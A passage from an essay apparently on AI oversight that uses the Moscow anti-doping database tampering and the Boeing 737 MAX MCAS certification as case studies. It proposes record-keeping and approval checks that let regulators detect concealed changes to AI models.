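An inspector could also look for a true record kept alongside the false one. Like the bomber crews, who couldn't do their job with false coordinates, engineers can't easily do theirs with false job names, because they need to know which run produced which version of a model, what data it used and why a run failed. A true record therefore probably exists for at least a while, perhaps in a team's notes or chat messages. Somebody also has to handle both records, as Knight did, and that person would be good to interview. The inspector should ask engineers to open the system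 they use every day rather than the report prepared for the visit.

### Two copies of a laboratory's database

The Moscow anti-doping laboratory kept its test results in a laboratory information management system (LIMS). The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) wanted that database because an investigation had found evidence of state-backed doping in Russian athletics. Russia's anti-doping agency had been suspended since 2015.

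WADA obtained its first copy in October 2017. The Sports Integrity Initiative, a sports news site, understands that it came from the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had exposed the scheme, and his colleague Timofei Sobolevsky. Someone had made the copy on 3 September 2015 with a standard database backup command. That December, WADA (2017) said that it held all the laboratory's testing data from January 2012 to August 2015, and that it had reconstructed the database and found it authentic.

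However, this copy didn't include the raw data. A LIMS entry might show that a sample contained a steroid, but the measurements behind that finding were in separate files from the laboratory's instruments. An athlete accused based only on the entry could reply that somebody had typed it in. The main source was also a man whom Russia was accusing of crimes.

WADA had some power to demand the rest. In September 2018 it reinstated the Russian agency on condition that WADA got access to the laboratory's data by the end of the year. Russia missed the deadline. Reuters' *WADA Says It Has Recovered Doping Data From Moscow Lab* (2019) reports that WADA's team recovered the data in January 2019. There were more than 1.5 million files. To check them, the investigators built what Reuters' *WADA to Begin Assessing Russian Doping Data* (2019) describes as a virtual version of the laboratory, where they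 could match the different kinds of data with one another.

The investigators then compared the two databases. If a suspicious result appeared in the 2015 copy but not in the 2019 one, at least one copy was wrong. The comparison alone couldn't show which, because someone in Moscow might have deleted the result or the whistleblowers might have invented it.

Evidence in the second copy helped to settle this. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reports that Russia said three of the laboratory's discs had been in constant use by the LIMS server. But all the activity on each disc had a single creation date: 6 July 2016 on the first, 5 July 2016 on the second and 14 August 2015 on the third. A disc in constant use would normally have dates spread over months or years. These discs looked more like somebody had filled each one in one go, and the dates themselves could be false, because a computer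 stamps whatever date its clock is set to.

WADA's compliance committee concluded that someone had made significant deletions or alterations in December 2018 and January 2019, after WADA had demanded the data and before its team could copy it. According to TASS, the committee said the culprits had back-dated computer systems and files to make it look as if nothing had changed since 2015. The News Courier's *Doping report obtained by AP shows depths of Russia cover-up* (2019) reports that they had also rewritten memos to make it seem that Rodchenkov was using the doping scheme to enrich himself.

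The Investigative Committee of Russia gave a different explanation. It said its own forensic examination had found the files genuine and the athletes' results unaltered. It also said that the laboratory's former managers had logged into the database from the United States and Germany in 2015 and 2016, and that it had given WADA a record of those logins.

Such visits could explain some changes in 2015 and 2016, but not those made in the last weeks before the handover. The Investigative Committee sealed off the laboratory's stored samples in June 2016, so by then it had controlled them for more than two years. The record of the visits would also need independent confirmation, because it came from the Russian side, whose files WADA had found to be back-dated. WADA's account is much more convincing, though WADA had a stake in the copy's authenticity because it had already vouched for it.

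Neither copy would have been enough without the other. The first showed which findings to look for, and the second supplied raw data and traces of the tampering. What an investigator could prove about a particular sample depended on what had survived:

| Finding in the 2015 copy? | Finding in the 2019 copy? | Raw data? | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Intact | A strong case against the athlete |
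| Yes | No | Intact or recoverable | A case against the athlete, and evidence of deletion |
| Yes | No | Gone | Evidence of deletion, but a weak case against the athlete |
| No | No | Gone | Nothing |

The situation in the third row was common. Inside the Games reports that the tampering could harm the cases of up to 145 of the 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples. Its source said some of those cases could still be salvaged, but many would fail. The comparison was therefore better evidence of tampering than of what the data had originally contained.

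This case supports keeping copies of important AI records outside the developer's control. A cryptographic hash would have shown that the 2019 database differed from the 2015 version, but only a copy could show which results were missing. The copy's date also matters, because the 2015 backup was made three years before WADA's demand, when nobody yet had a reason to prepare it for inspection.

The outside copy should also include the evidence behind each conclusion. An approval record that gives only b7's coding score of 71 is like a LIMS entry without raw data. If the developer later disputes the score or says the test was faulty, an investigator will need the model's answers and the model version that produced them. The answers are usually small enough to copy. The model is much more valuable and more dangerous to store elsewhere, so a regulator might have to accept a copy that the developer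 and an outside custodian can only open together.

### An approval that stayed the same while the aircraft changed

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher up. In certain steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

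Most of the sequence of events comes from two inquiries. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's internal watchdog, compiled a timeline from Boeing's application in January 2012 to the second crash. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others.

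| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing never shares this |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system | A Boeing employee who does certification work for the FAA agrees to the plan |
| 30 March 2016, 8:00 am | Two leaders of the programme approve a stronger MCAS | – |
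| 30 March 2016, 11:16 am | The chief technical pilot asks to remove MCAS from the crew manual | An official agrees, unaware of the redesign |
| Summer 2016 | Test flights continue | The FAA's test pilots know of the change |
| November–December 2016 | Boeing submits a safety analysis of the stabiliser | The FAA accepts it and delegates its approval to Boeing |
| 8 March 2017 | – | The FAA certifies the aircraft |
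| January 2019 | – | The FAA makes its first detailed analysis of MCAS |

Before the March 2016 redesign, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline passengers would rarely experience. After test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much.

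An international review team, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some other documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, to describe the low-speed expansion. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports a similar finding by the inspector general, that Boeing never sent the FAA documents detailing the change.

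The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general they did not know about it. The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until after the first crash. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that several of the engineers said this analysis was the first time anyone had shown them how the whole system worked.

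Some of the people at Boeing who approved MCAS didn't fully understand it either. The chief project engineer, who signed off the redesign, didn't know that it relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Other employees had raised both points. In December 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble, and after a test flight in June 2016, others discussed how MCAS kept working against the pilot. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but that he didn't think this was a safety problem. Boeing's experts decided that crews could handle it.

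### Concealment or poor communication?

The clearest sign of concealment is from before the redesign. In meeting minutes sent in June 2013 and quoted in the House committee's report, Boeing staff warned that stressing the newness of MCAS could mean more certification work and pilot training. They agreed to keep using the name inside the company but to tell outsiders that MCAS was an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to an entry in Boeing's tracking database, the reason was that every new term meant changing manuals and training, which cost money. Calling MCAS an addition was technically accurate, but it made a new function on a commercial aircraft sound routine, and the minutes show that some employees intended this.

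American prosecutors went further, but on a narrower matter. In an agreement with Boeing, the Department of Justice states that two of the company's technical pilots deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. The department also decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, but later reached another deal that let the company avoid prosecution, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*.

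But Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA and foreign regulators about MCAS by name, and had said that the final version also worked at low speed. FAA staff had watched it operate during test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing provided some of this information and in places described MCAS as new. Boeing's plan for the redesign also included sessions for FAA pilots to try it in a simulator and in the air, which would be very unlikely if the company were trying to hide the change from the whole agency.

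The FAA's procedures also contributed a great deal. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the inspector general's finding that the agency relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and that it didn't focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as a significant change. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA produced 88 papers on technical issues with the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS. In a draft review after the first crash, it found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules. The department blamed "a lack of effective communication", according to ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*.

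The events of 30 March 2016 are the hardest to classify. The request to delete MCAS from the manual came three hours and 16 minutes after the programme's leaders approved the redesign. The timing looks suspicious, but the committee couldn't determine whether the technical pilot who sent the request knew about the decision. He may have known and withheld the most important fact, or Boeing may have failed to tell him. The timestamps would be the same either way, so only testimony or other messages could show which happened.

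The evidence as a whole suggests that some Boeing employees deliberately downplayed MCAS, and that fragmented communication then kept the redesign from the people who most needed to know about it. The House committee says it is difficult to know whether Boeing's failure to tell pilots was deliberate deception or bad judgement.

### Approvals that expire when the system changes

The name MCAS covered at least three different systems, and only the first could accurately be described as existing and limited. Boeing built that one for a military refuelling aircraft. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The first MAX version relied on one sensor and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, and the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees.

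An AI model's name can mislead a regulator in the same way. If engineers keep training a model named b7 and connect it to new tools after the safety team has approved it, the record will still show two signatures for b7, but nobody will have approved the system that is running.

To prevent this, an approval should specify the exact file of model parameters it covers, the model's tools and permissions, and the limit on computation per task. An automatic check could then compare those details with the deployment record every day and flag any mismatch, without having to judge whether the model had become more capable.

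The difficulty is deciding which mismatches matter. Developers change their internal models constantly, so cancelling an approval after every change would bring work to a halt. Letting the developer decide which changes are significant would repeat the FAA's mistake. One partial solution is to measure each change against the version that was approved rather than against yesterday's version. MCAS's limit rose in a single step, but five increases of a third each would have had the same effect:

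0.6 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 2.5

A rule that flagged only increases of at least 50% would miss all five if it compared each version with the one before, but it would catch the second if it compared each version with the original.

The House committee's report also describes how Boeing removed lightning protection from about 40 sets of wings for another aircraft, the 787, before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019, and FAA management reversed that decision a week later. One official believed Boeing had gone ahead so that refusal would be too expensive. An AI developer's safety team could face similar pressure if the whole research staff already depends on a new model, which is another reason to compare the date the model was approved with the date staff got access.

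### Why these cases flatter the records

Investigators reconstructed all three cases after the event. Knight testified about three years after the raids ended. WADA found the deletions only after Russia handed over the data, and by then most of the tests in question were at least four years old. The FAA first examined MCAS in detail almost three years after Boeing strengthened it, by which time 189 people had died. If the America First Policy Institute's estimate is right, a regulator may have only about two months to detect an AI capability gain before its announcement.

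The investigators also knew what to look for in a huge archive because of a witness, a whistleblower or a crash. The 2013 minutes stand out among 600,000 pages because we now know what MCAS did. An inspector who read them in 2016 might have taken them for an ordinary argument about terminology. We also can't count the cases in which the witness stayed silent or nobody kept an old copy.

The facts in dispute in these cases were also fairly definite. They included which side of a border a bomb fell on, whether a sample contained a steroid, and the stabiliser's limit, which Boeing's own documents gave in degrees. Compute logs don't record a model's capability, and the developer may not have measured it yet. An AI investigator with complete and accurate records could still need to run the model to find out what it can do.

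The inquiries also had more power than most AI regulators have now. WADA could make the Russian agency's reinstatement depend on getting the data, and the FAA could have refused to certify the MAX. A developer that uses a model only internally doesn't need anyone's certificate. California's attorney general can demand records, but by his own account he had obtained very few from OpenAI after seven weeks.

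Of the three cases, only Boeing's offers a check that could plausibly have worked in time. An internal Boeing specification dated 30 March 2016 gave the new limit of 2.5 degrees. A routine comparison with the certification papers would have shown the difference almost a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, even if nobody suspected Boeing of anything.
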